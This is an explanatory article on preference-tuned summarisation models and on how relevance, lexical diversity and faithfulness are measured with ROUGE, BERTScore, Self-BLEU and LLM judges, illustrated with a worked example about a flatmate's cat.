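# Relevance, lexical diversity and faithfulness in preference-tuned summarisers, and how they are measured

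## Preference-tuned summarisers and the three qualities being measured

A preference-tuned summariser is a language model that has learned from people's choices between summaries as well as from finished examples. In *SparsePO*, Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) tuned such a model on Reddit posts. Its summaries were closer to the human-written ones than those from rival methods, and about as varied in wording. They did worse on EDNA, a single score that combines how faithful a set of summaries is to its source with how much the summaries differ in content.

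Both results can hold at once, because the measures compare a summary with different things. A relevance score compares it with a summary that a person wrote, a diversity score with the model's other summaries of the same document, and a faithfulness score with the document itself. Take a short post of the kind people put on Reddit:

> My flatmate Dana moved out in March and left her cat with me. She promised to pay for its food but has sent nothing. My landlord says the cat must go by Friday.

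Suppose the poster sums this up as "My flatmate left her cat with me and has not paid for its food." That sentence is the reference summary, the human-written text with which researchers compare a system's output. Suppose also that a model, asked four times, returns these:

- **S1:** My flatmate left her cat with me and has now paid for its food.
- **S2:** My flatmate dumped her cat here and sends nothing towards feeding it.
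- **S3:** The landlord wants Dana's cat gone by Friday.
- **S4:** My flatmate left her cat with me and has not paid for its food.

S4 matches the reference word for word. S1 differs by one word and is false. S2 is the same news in different words, and S3 includes the deadline, which the reference leaves out.

### How preference tuning works

Developers start with a pretrained language model, which predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They then train it to give high probability to human-written summaries, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that this training does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms. In the cat summary, writing "now" for "not" and writing "meals" for "food" each count as one wrong token. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and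 colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, describe supervised fine-tuning as imitation of good behaviour, and learning from feedback as an attempt to recover the goal behind that behaviour. Learning from feedback assumes that a number can express the goal and that a neural network can learn to produce that number.

To collect feedback, Stiennon and colleagues hired labellers to read Reddit posts and pick the better of two summaries of each, and they released 64,832 such comparisons. Their instructions listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, with more weight on the items nearer the top. Accuracy is therefore only one of six criteria, and variety is not among them. A labeller choosing between two summaries also has no way to reward variety. The choices are noisy too. On one subset, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with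 each other 73% of the time.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the pairs to train a reward model, a network that gives each summary a score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here *x* is the document, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are two summaries of it, and *r* is the reward. The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers *y*₁. This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so equal rewards give 50%. If S4 scores one point above S1, the formula predicts that labellers will choose S4 about 73% of the time.

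A reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the summariser to earn more reward without straying too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

π is the summariser in training, which this literature calls the policy. *D* is the collection of documents, and 𝔼 is the average over those documents and the summaries π writes for them. π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model, usually as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and is unrelated to the reference summary. *D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far π differs from that copy. It is computed by dividing the probability π gives a summary it wrote by the probability π_ref gives the same summary, taking the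 logarithm, and averaging over many such summaries. It is zero when the two models give every summary the same probability.

Beta (β) sets how much the reward falls as the tuned model drifts from the reference model. If the tuned model is four times as likely as the reference model to write some summary, the logarithm of the ratio is about 1.39. At β = 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used in their main runs, this lowers the reward by about 0.07. A smaller β permits more drift. With the same starting model and the same reward model, halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the divergence from 3.8 to 19.0. The researchers intended the KL term to keep the summariser from collapsing onto one kind of output, so β affects variety as well as drift. They also intended it to keep the summaries close to those on which the reward model was trained.

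Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. They began from the known form of the best solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

In words, take the reference model's probability for each summary, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by *Z*(*x*) so that the probabilities add up to one. Computing *Z*(*x*) would mean summing over every possible summary, which is too expensive. But it depends only on the document. Solve the equation for the reward, put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula, and *Z*(*x*) cancels, because that formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same document. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly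 from the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The labeller preferred *y_w* to *y_l*, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. Training raises the probability of the preferred summary and lowers that of the rejected one, each relative to the reference model, with the largest updates for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). SparsePO is a variant that gives different tokens different weights.

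### From probabilities to a summary

A trained model outputs only probabilities for the next token. A decoding method turns these probabilities into text, and the choice of method affects how varied the text is as much as training does.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial summaries, extends each by one token, discards all but the most probable results, and repeats until the summaries are complete. It approximates the single most probable summary and produces the same output every time. Narayan, Simões and colleagues (2022) introduced EDNA in *A Well-Composed Text is Half Done!* and used a beam size of eight. They note that beam search works well for producing one good output but poorly for producing several different ones.

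Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Suppose that after "My flatmate left her" the model gives "cat" 0.70, "pet" 0.20, "kitten" 0.07 and "sofa" 0.03. Plain sampling will then choose "sofa" about three times in a hundred. Temperature changes these probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and lower values shift probability towards the likely tokens. At 0.5, "cat" rises to 0.91 and "pet" falls to 0.07. At zero the model always takes the most likely token. Nucleus sampling instead draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value *p*. With *p* = 0.95 and temperature 1, that set is "cat", "pet" and "kitten". At temperature 0.5 it is only "cat" and "pet".

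Stiennon and colleagues used temperature zero in their final human evaluations because it gave better summaries than higher settings. To measure variety, Christopoulou and colleagues drew five summaries of each post using nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.95 at four temperatures from 0.25 to 1.0. Nucleus sampling excludes the least likely tokens but can still select bad ones. Narayan, Simões and colleagues show a summary of a football article, also sampled with *p* = 0.95, that calls the newspaper's staff "hovercraft reporters".

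### Three datasets and their reference summaries

Most of the relevant experiments use one of three English datasets. One of these, Reddit TL;DR, contains Reddit posts and reference summaries written by the posters themselves under the label "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon and colleagues cut about three million posts down to 123,169, keeping only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Researchers still use the dataset to test new training methods, as in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025).

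CNN/DailyMail began as a reading comprehension dataset. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) collected news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, along with the bullet points the sites attach to them. They hid one name in a bullet point and asked models to fill it in. Later researchers joined each article's bullet points together and treated them as a summary. According to the dataset's description on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, each article's author wrote its bullet points.

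Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum from 226,711 BBC articles, using each article's introductory sentence as the reference summary. A professional writer, typically the article's author, wrote that sentence. The summaries reword the articles heavily. About 83% of their two-word sequences do not appear in the article, compared with about 54% for each of the CNN and Daily Mail datasets.

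A reference summary is one acceptable summary, and sometimes not a very good one. In all three datasets, the person who wrote the reference knew more than the document contains, or at least was free to put things differently. One Reddit poster, asking for advice about a date at the beach, was "a bit scared" in the post and "terrified" in the summary. An XSum introduction can state a fact that the rest of the article never repeats. The labellers working for Stiennon and colleagues preferred the larger tuned model's summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time, after an adjustment for length. On CNN/DailyMail, they preferred the article's first three sentences to the official highlights.

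### Relevance, diversity and faithfulness

Relevance is how well a summary covers the content that matters. *SummEval* (2020), a study of how to evaluate news summaries, asked annotators to consider whether a summary held all and only the important points, so padding counts against it as well as omission. *OpeNLGauge* (2025), a method for scoring text with language models, treats relevance as more subjective than agreement with the source because people can reasonably disagree about which points are important. In S3, for example, the Friday deadline is arguably the most urgent fact in the post, but the poster's own summary leaves it out. Researchers mostly avoid this disagreement by measuring similarity to the reference summary, which makes one writer's selection the standard.

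Diversity is a property of a set of summaries, and it comes in two forms. Lexical diversity is how much the summaries of one document differ in wording, and semantic diversity is how much they differ in meaning. S2 and S4 tell the same story in mostly different words, so as a pair they have high lexical diversity and low semantic diversity. S1 and S4 have low lexical diversity and high semantic diversity, because their wording is nearly identical but their meanings are opposite. To test whether automatic measures could detect differences in content, Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, had crowdworkers write sets of responses that always varied in wording but varied in content only on request. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), a study of sentences about everyday situations, measures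 of wording and measures of content agreed little with one another. The paper also warns that a random collection of sentences looks diverse on both kinds of measure, so a diversity score means little until somebody has checked the quality of the text.

Faithfulness is whether the source document supports everything the summary says. Other papers call much the same thing "consistency" or "accuracy". *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if it contains any span of words that the document does not support. It calls the error intrinsic when the summary misrepresents material from the document, as S1 does with the payment, and extrinsic when the summary adds material the document never mentions. The OpenAI study used a less strict rule. Its labellers could give a summary with any unsupported statement,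 however small, at most five on a seven-point accuracy scale.

A summary is faithful if the source supports what it says, whether or not it is true. If Dana really did lose her job in March, a summary that said so would be true but unfaithful, because the post doesn't mention a job. If Dana did send the money and the bank lost it, S4 would still be faithful, because it reports what the post says. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls correct additions that are absent from the source "factual hallucinations", and acknowledges that they could sometimes improve a summary. They might help a reader who wants background, but a reader who wants to know what the document says can't tell them from inventions.

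Most people need only one summary. Someone deciding whether to open a long post doesn't need the model to be able to write a different one. Several summaries are useful to an editor who wants alternatives, and to developers, who need two different summaries for a labeller to choose between. Developers also use best-of-N sampling, in which they draw many summaries and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Stiennon and colleagues drew as many as 512 for a single post. This doesn't help if the candidates are all alike. But an alternative that is unfaithful to the document has no value, as Narayan and colleagues point out in the EDNA paper. S1 makes the four cat summaries more varied in content, but it is unfaithful, so it is no use to the editor or the developer.

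## Relevance, measured by ROUGE and BERTScore

The Document Understanding Conference was an annual contest for summarising systems. Lin estimated in *ROUGE* (2004) that asking people whether summaries cover the right points would take more than 3,000 hours at that scale, even with only a few simple questions per summary. With Lin's alternative, people write reference summaries once, and a program counts the words that each system's summary shares with the references. BERTScore, a later measure, compares numerical representations of the words instead of their spelling. Both measure similarity to the references, and researchers treat a high score as a sign of relevance.

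### Shared words: ROUGE

An n-gram is a run of *n* neighbouring words. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with the reference, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighbouring words. Precision is the number of matches divided by the number of n-grams in the summary, so it falls when the summary contains words that the reference lacks. Recall is the number of matches divided by the number of n-grams in the reference, so it falls when the summary leaves words out. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

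$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Lin defined ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as recall alone. On that definition a longer summary can only gain, and papers now usually give F1.

S2, the summary that says the flatmate "dumped" the cat, has 12 words, and the poster's reference has 14. They share five: "my", "flatmate", "her", "cat" and "and". Precision is 5/12, recall is 5/14, and F1 is 10/26, or 0.38.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has *m* words, the summary has *n*, and the longest common subsequence has *L*, then recall is *L*/*m*, precision is *L*/*n*, and

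$$F_1=\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Lin uses the reference "police killed the gunman" to show why word order matters. The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one pair of neighbouring words with it, so they tie on ROUGE-2, but the first scores 0.75 on ROUGE-L and the second 0.5.

For S1 the longest common subsequence is 13 words, everything except "now", and the score is 26/28. For S3 it is the single word "cat", and the score is 2/22. These are the F1 scores for all four cat summaries, treating anything between two spaces as a word:

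| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Faithful to the post? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (has "now paid") | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 | No |
| S2 ("dumped her cat here") | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.38 | Yes |
| S3 (the landlord's deadline) | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.09 | Yes |
| S4 (same as the reference) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |

Apart from S4, which is the reference, the false summary scores highest on all three versions by a wide margin, and a faithful one scores lowest. S2's score is reduced by its wording, while S3's is reduced by its content.

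### Similar words: BERTScore

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) aims to fix the problem that S2 illustrates. In one of its examples, the reference is "people like foreign cars". Older measures based on matching words score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the latter means the same as the reference.

BERTScore first runs both texts through a pretrained language model such as BERT, which turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model computes each vector from the whole sentence, so "bank" gets one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan". Researchers therefore call these vectors contextual embeddings. Tokens that are used in similar ways in similar contexts tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors' directions match. It is 1 when the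 directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

The program then matches tokens greedily. Each token in the reference takes its most similar partner in the summary, even if another token has already taken the same one, and the average of these similarities is the recall. Running the match the other way, from the summary to the reference, gives the precision. With *u*₁ to *u_m* for the reference's vectors and *v*₁ to *v_n* for the summary's:

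$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\cos(u_i,v_j),\qquad P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\cos(u_i,v_j)$$

F1 combines the two as before.

S2 should gain from this because "dumped" can match "left", "nothing" can match "not", and "feeding" can match "food". ROUGE gave no credit for these words. S3 should gain much less, because the reference doesn't mention the landlord or the deadline. BERTScore allows more variation in wording than ROUGE, but it still measures a summary against the content chosen for the reference.

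It may also do little about S1. Thirteen of the reference's fourteen words have an identical match there. If each word is one token, and those thirteen match perfectly and "not" has no match, then recall is still 13/14. In practice "not" will partly match some word, probably "now", so the loss from that word is likely to be smaller still. Changing "not" to "now" also alters the vectors of nearby words such as "paid", which should lower recall somewhat. Zhang and colleagues found BERTScore more robust than other measures on PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Even so, in *Trust but Verify*, a survey of ways to measure faithfulness, Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025) report that BERTScore can make summaries look more faithful than they are.

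BERTScore has two optional adjustments. The first, inverse document frequency (idf) weighting, makes rare words count for more. A word's weight is minus the natural logarithm of the share of references that contain it, so a word found in half of them weighs 0.69 and one found in a thousandth of them weighs 6.9. This makes sense for "landlord", but "not" is a common word, so the weighting would probably reduce the penalty for S1's error.

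Baseline rescaling makes BERTScores easier to read but does not change the ranking of systems. Raw scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored a million pairs of unrelated sentences, took the average *b*, and rescaled each score *s* to (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). If *b* is 0.83, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.41.

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, and it agreed with human ratings better than existing measures did. Those tasks leave the writer little choice about content, whereas a summariser has to decide what to leave out.

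### When someone else writes the reference

If a friend of the poster had written the reference and cared most about the deadline, it might have read "My landlord wants the cat gone by Friday." The ROUGE-L scores would then be 0.75 for S3, 0.20 for S2 and 0.18 for S1, reversing the order of the three. S4, which had a perfect score against the earlier reference, would tie with the false S1 at 0.18.

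Using both references helps somewhat. Lin's rule for several references is to compare the summary with each and keep the highest score. This raises S3 to second place with 0.75, because the second reference allows for a different choice of content. S1 is still first with 0.93, because adding a reference doesn't lower the score of a false statement that closely resembles the first reference.

Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Should Not Ignore Variation*, measured how much this matters on real data. They used three collections in which several people had summarised the same document:

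- the 100 news articles of *SummEval*, with 11 references each;
- GUMSum, 48 documents from 12 genres, with five references each;
- DUC2004, 489 news documents, most with four references of at most 75 characters.

They first scored each human summary against the other human summaries of the same document. These scores should be high if similarity to a reference shows quality, but the average ROUGE-L was between 25 and 29 out of 100 on all three collections. Scores also varied widely within a document. On the SummEval articles, the best and worst human summaries of an article differed by about 35 points of ROUGE-1 on average, while the outputs of all the summarising systems together spanned less than 20. The comparison is rough because the two ranges use slightly different sets of references, but it suggests that changing the human writer can affect a score more than changing the system does.

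Researchers usually care about averages over a whole dataset, where some of this variation cancels out. So Casola and colleagues picked one reference at random for each document, ranked the systems by average score, and repeated this 100 times. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. On the SummEval articles, with 20 systems, the average tau was 0.62 for ROUGE-L and 0.79 for BERTScore. Ignoring ties, this means that changing the references reversed the order of, on average, about 36 of the 190 pairs of systems for ROUGE-L and about 20 for BERTScore. In the worst case for ROUGE-L, two sets of references gave rankings with a tau of 0.04.

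Casola and colleagues conclude that measures based on meaning are more stable than word counts, and recommend them where there is only one reference. Their other two collections support this less well for BERTScore. Its average tau was 0.17 on GUMSum, compared with 0.35 for ROUGE-L, and 0.71 on DUC2004, compared with 0.99. These figures are uncertain because each collection had only four systems to rank, which makes six pairs. BLEURT, a measure trained on human ratings, had an average tau of 0.86 or above on all three collections.

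Stability is also a weak requirement, since a program that ranked systems by summary length would give the same order every time.

ROUGE becomes steadier with more references, but on the SummEval articles, under Lin's highest-score rule, it needed between five and ten references to match BERTScore with one. Reddit TL;DR has one reference per post. Both measures are still used despite these limitations. Casola and colleagues counted 21 papers with "summarization" in the title at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main conference. Of these, 71% used ROUGE and 52% used BERTScore.

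### From similarity to relevance

A score against a reference measures relevance only if the reference has the right content and summaries with the same content get similar scores, and both conditions often fail.

Human ratings provide an overall check on these measures. For *SummEval*, three experts rated the relevance of summaries by 16 systems from 1 to 5. *SummEval* then compared the experts' ranking of the systems with the rankings from automatic measures, which used 11 references per article. Kendall's tau was 0.41 for ROUGE-1, 0.24 for ROUGE-L and 0.43 for BERTScore. Ignoring ties, ROUGE-L put about 62% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the experts, and BERTScore about 71%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the experts, which was greatest for relevance and coherence. The correlation is weaker for single documents. Casola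 and colleagues found little or no correlation between automatic scores and human ratings at that level, and adding references did not help on GUMSum, where all the outputs came from large language models.

The quality of the references explains part of this. In *SummEval*, the experts also rated the official CNN/DailyMail references, treating them like any other summary, and gave them 3.77 for relevance. The first three sentences of the article got 4.14, and the best system got 4.27. Many references contained links to or teasers for other stories, and one ended by inviting readers to click for the latest Manchester United news. A system that left out such a line would lose recall. Casola and colleagues scored the official references against the ten that crowdworkers had written for the same articles. On measures that count shared words, the official references did worse than every system's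 output in all cases but one.

In another experiment, *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) deliberately worsened the references for a set of scientific articles by replacing more and more of them, each with three random sentences from its article. ROUGE-1's agreement with human ratings of relevance was sensitive to this change. This is a particular worry for datasets that researchers collected from the web without checking, and all three datasets in common use here began that way.

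The other condition fails when a good summary is worded differently from the reference. Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021), in *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, read 600 pairs of documents and references, 200 each from XSum, CNN/DailyMail and a headline dataset called Gigaword. They sorted the sound pairs by whether the reference copied the document, paraphrased it or drew an inference from it, and compared existing systems' scores across the groups. On CNN/DailyMail and Gigaword, scores were highest where the reference copied and lowest where it drew an inference. Yet the low-scoring summaries they read were coherent and faithful, and on CNN/DailyMail a trained fact-checking classifier gave results consistent with this. They argue that faithful summaries often score low because the references lack variety. A single reference provides only one accepted wording, which a system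 is more likely to match when both it and the human writer have copied from the document.

They did not collect extra references to test this directly, but on CNN/DailyMail they compared the automatic measures with human counts of how many of the reference's points each summary contained. The measures agreed with the human counts most when the reference copied from the article, and considerably less when it paraphrased. Large language models reword a great deal, so the problem may have grown since. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) notes that even BERTScore, which was designed to allow for paraphrase, tends to give these models' summaries scores that are too low.

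### Details that only the human writer knew

A reference can also contain things that the document does not. The poster of the cat story knows why Dana left. Suppose the poster's summary had been "My flatmate lost her job and left her cat with me", while the post still said nothing about a job. Compare two model summaries:

- "My flatmate moved out and left her cat with me."
- "My flatmate lost her job and left me her cat."

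The faithful summary, about moving out, gets a ROUGE-L of 16/21, or 0.76. The summary about the job gets 18/21, or 0.86. The model could only have guessed about the job, but the guess raised the summary's score.

Most XSum references contain details that their articles don't support. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* had three annotators check the references for 500 XSum articles, and 76.9% contained at least one word that all three marked as unsupported. Tejaswin and colleagues used coarser categories and put the share at about 55% for XSum, against 18% for CNN/DailyMail. The unsupported details in XSum are mostly true, since they come from the journalists who wrote the articles.

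One of the 500 articles reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The reference summary gives the year of the election, 2016, which the article never mentions. A fine-tuned GPT model also produced "2016", which raised its ROUGE-1 score, but its summary called the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and said he was seeking the Labour nomination. Another summary called Sadiq Khan a former mayor. Both got the central fact wrong, but the first scored 42.4 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 and the second scored 35.3.

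With references like these, similarity to the reference is a poor guide to faithfulness. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* compared automatic scores with annotators' judgements of faithfulness using Spearman's correlation, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. The correlation was 0.20 for ROUGE-1, 0.16 for ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, 0.19 for BERTScore, and 0.43 for an entailment classifier, which compares the summary with the document. These figures date from 2020 and describe older, weaker systems on an unusually difficult dataset. On CNN/DailyMail, where systems copied much more, *SummEval* found that ROUGE-2 ranked systems by factual consistency fairly well, with a tau of 0.59, but tau was only 0.15 for ROUGE-L and 0.04 for BERTScore. ROUGE-2 probably did well because a system that copies long stretches of an article is usually faithful and also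 shares many phrases with references that copied from it.

TL;DR probably falls between these datasets, since its posters' summaries also sometimes depart from their posts. A model tuned to write more like these posters could therefore score higher on ROUGE and BERTScore partly by departing from the posts too.

### ROUGE and BERTScore against LLM judges

Many researchers now give a large language model the document and the summary and ask it for a rating. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared such judges with 14 automatic measures on seven datasets containing more than 1,500 summaries that people had rated. The documents ranged from short news articles to legal and scientific texts of up to 27,000 words. Measures that count shared words, including ROUGE, correlated weakly or even negatively with the human ratings. The LLM judges did substantially better, especially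 on the quality of the language, and so did neural measures built for specific tasks such as checking consistency. BERTScore belongs to neither of these groups. The study set out to evaluate summaries by comparing them with the source document, so its result for ROUGE bears less directly on the usual practice of comparing a summary with a human-written one.

A measure that outperforms ROUGE can still agree fairly poorly with experts. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) had two models, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3.5, rate 320 SummEval summaries, and compared their ratings with the experts' using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For relevance, alpha was 0.48 for Gemma-3 and 0.52 for Qwen-3.5. For fluency, it was below zero for both. These values are not comparable with the tau values above, because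 alpha was calculated over individual summaries and tau over whole systems.

In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that nine judge models, of between 1 and 12 billion parameters, rarely chose a human summary over a machine summary of the same article. They kept only articles whose human summary was about 100 words long and asked the machines for the same length. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a choice only if it stayed the same. For eight of the nine judges, the preference for the machine summary was stronger when the two texts had fewer words in common. The judges showed the same pattern even when the machine summary came from a model with a billion parameters.

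The judges may still be right, since about half of the articles came from CNN/DailyMail, where experts also find the human summaries mediocre. But people do not always share the judges' preference. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), annotators compared human summaries with those of five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, on a five-point scale, but found GPT's and Claude's more coherent. The human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew when the researchers commissioned new human summaries that the models could not have seen in training. Carefully written human summaries are therefore still a reasonable target, though scraped ones may not be.

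ROUGE and small LLM judges probably err in opposite directions when scoring preference-tuned summarisers. ROUGE gives higher scores to text that resembles one person's summary, including that person's quirks and outside knowledge, while small LLM judges seem to favour text that reads as if a language model wrote it. A gain on both would therefore be more convincing than a gain on only one.

### Why researchers keep using them

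Low compute is still a good reason to use ROUGE and BERTScore. Once a dataset has references, ROUGE needs only some counting and BERTScore needs one pass through a fairly small model, so a developer can run either on thousands of summaries after every change to the training.

The scores are also repeatable. ROUGE gives the same number every time for the same texts and settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that LLM judges can be expensive and opaque, and can give different verdicts for different prompts or on different runs, especially when the model is a closed commercial one. However, ROUGE and BERTScore depend on their settings, which papers do not always make clear. On the SummEval articles, Casola and colleagues report a BERTScore of 90.1 out of 100 for GPT-4o, while *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* reports 0.41 out of 1 for the same model.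 The two studies used different prompts, but nearly all of the gap must come from baseline rescaling.

The last argument is that a summariser can get a perfect score on a measure of only whether the document supports the summary by copying the document's first sentence. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* raises this problem and recommends pairing such measures with one that uses a reference, like ROUGE. In the cat post, the first sentence is "My flatmate Dana moved out in March and left her cat with me." It is faithful but leaves out both the unpaid food and the deadline. Its longest common subsequence with the poster's reference is seven words, and its ROUGE-L is 14/27, or 0.52. With ROUGE-L, copying no longer gets a perfect score, but it still scores higher than S2, which is also faithful and mentions the food.

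How well a summariser can score on ROUGE by copying an article's opening depends on the dataset. News articles put the main points first, and on CNN/DailyMail the first three sentences score 0.361 on ROUGE-L, level with the 0.360 of the Pointer-Generator, a well-known neural summariser from 2017. The experts in *SummEval* rated those sentences more relevant than the Pointer-Generator's summaries, so the score was not misleading in that case. Copying the opening works much less well on XSum, because XSum removes the introductory sentence from each article and uses it as the reference.

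## Lexical diversity, measured by Self-BLEU

Self-BLEU compares a summary with the model's other outputs, so it needs no reference summary. It adapts BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002 to score machine translations against human ones.

### From BLEU to Self-BLEU

BLEU computes the precision of the text being scored, called the candidate, against the reference, separately for n-grams of one, two, three and four words. It clips the counts, so an n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference contains "cat" once, the candidate "cat cat cat cat" has a single-word precision of 1/4, whereas without clipping it would be 1.

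BLEU combines the four precisions by their geometric mean: multiply them and take the fourth root. A zero for any length therefore makes the whole score zero. Since precision ignores whatever the candidate leaves out, BLEU also applies a brevity penalty to candidates shorter than the reference. With *c* words in the candidate and *r* in the reference:

$$\text{BLEU}=\min\!\left(1,\;e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

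When S4 ("has not paid") is the candidate and S1 ("has now paid") is the reference, there is no brevity penalty because both have 14 words. The one changed word prevents one single word, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four from matching, so the precisions are 13/14, 11/13, 9/12 and 7/11, and BLEU is 0.78. S4 and S2 ("dumped her cat here") share five words and two pairs, "my flatmate" and "her cat", but no run of three, so their BLEU is 0.

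Self-BLEU is meant to measure overlap in wording, so a low score is not evidence that summaries differ in content. Two summaries that report the same news in different words can score very low, and two that contradict each other can score high if they share most of their wording.

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, were the first to use BLEU to compare a model's outputs with each other. They were comparing generators that write sentences without a source document and wanted to detect mode collapse, in which a generator keeps producing one sentence or a few close variants of it. They scored each generated sentence with all the others as its references and averaged the results, so a higher Self-BLEU means less variety.

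Narayan and colleagues used the name Self-BLEU for a different calculation. They sampled five summaries of each document and averaged the BLEU scores of the ten possible pairs. This is the version that measures a summariser's lexical diversity.

The two calculations can give very different scores for the same texts. Among the four cat summaries, five of the six pairs score 0 and the sixth scores 0.78, so the pairwise average is 0.78/6, or 0.13. In the Texygen version, S1 and S4 score 0.78 each, because each has the other among its references, while S2 and S3 score 0. The average is 0.39, three times as high.

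### What else changes the score

Technical settings that papers often leave out can move Self-BLEU a good deal. Smoothing, for instance, replaces zero precisions with small positive numbers, so that short texts don't all score 0. One common form adds one to the top and bottom of each precision for runs of two or more words. Tokenisation, the rule for splitting text into units, matters as well. These are the scores for the two cat pairs under four settings:

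| Setting | S4 and S1 (opposite meanings) | S4 and S2 (same news) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of up to four words, no smoothing | 0.78 | 0 |
| The same, with add-one smoothing | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| The same as the first, full stop as its own token | 0.80 | 0 |
| Runs of up to two words, no smoothing | 0.89 | 0.23 |

Self-BLEU depends most on the maximum length of the runs of words it compares. For one model Zhu and colleagues tested, the score was 0.92 with runs of up to two words and 0.41 with runs of up to five.

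The number of samples affects the score in the Texygen version, because each extra text is another place to find a match. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that the Texygen paper leaves this number unclear, and uses 1,000 sentences, each scored against the other 999. In the pairwise version, extra samples make the average less noisy but should not systematically raise or lower it.

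Decoding also has a large effect. At temperature zero, all five summaries are identical and Self-BLEU is 1. With the same summariser on XSum, Narayan and colleagues got 0.31 from nucleus sampling and 0.59 from their own method, which samples a list of names and other entities and then uses beam search to generate a summary based on it. A comparison of two training methods is therefore fair only if both models use the same decoding settings. Even then, the same temperature may increase variety more in one model's output than in the other's.

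Length affects Self-BLEU in more than one way. A longer summary can cover more of the document and so share more phrases with the other summaries, while the brevity penalty lowers the score when a short candidate is compared with a long reference. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, found a low correlation between length and Self-BLEU across different models' news summaries. But when they cut every summary to the length of the shortest one for that article, the two highest scores on CNN/DailyMail, 0.047 and 0.036, fell to zero. They advise reporting average length beside any diversity score.

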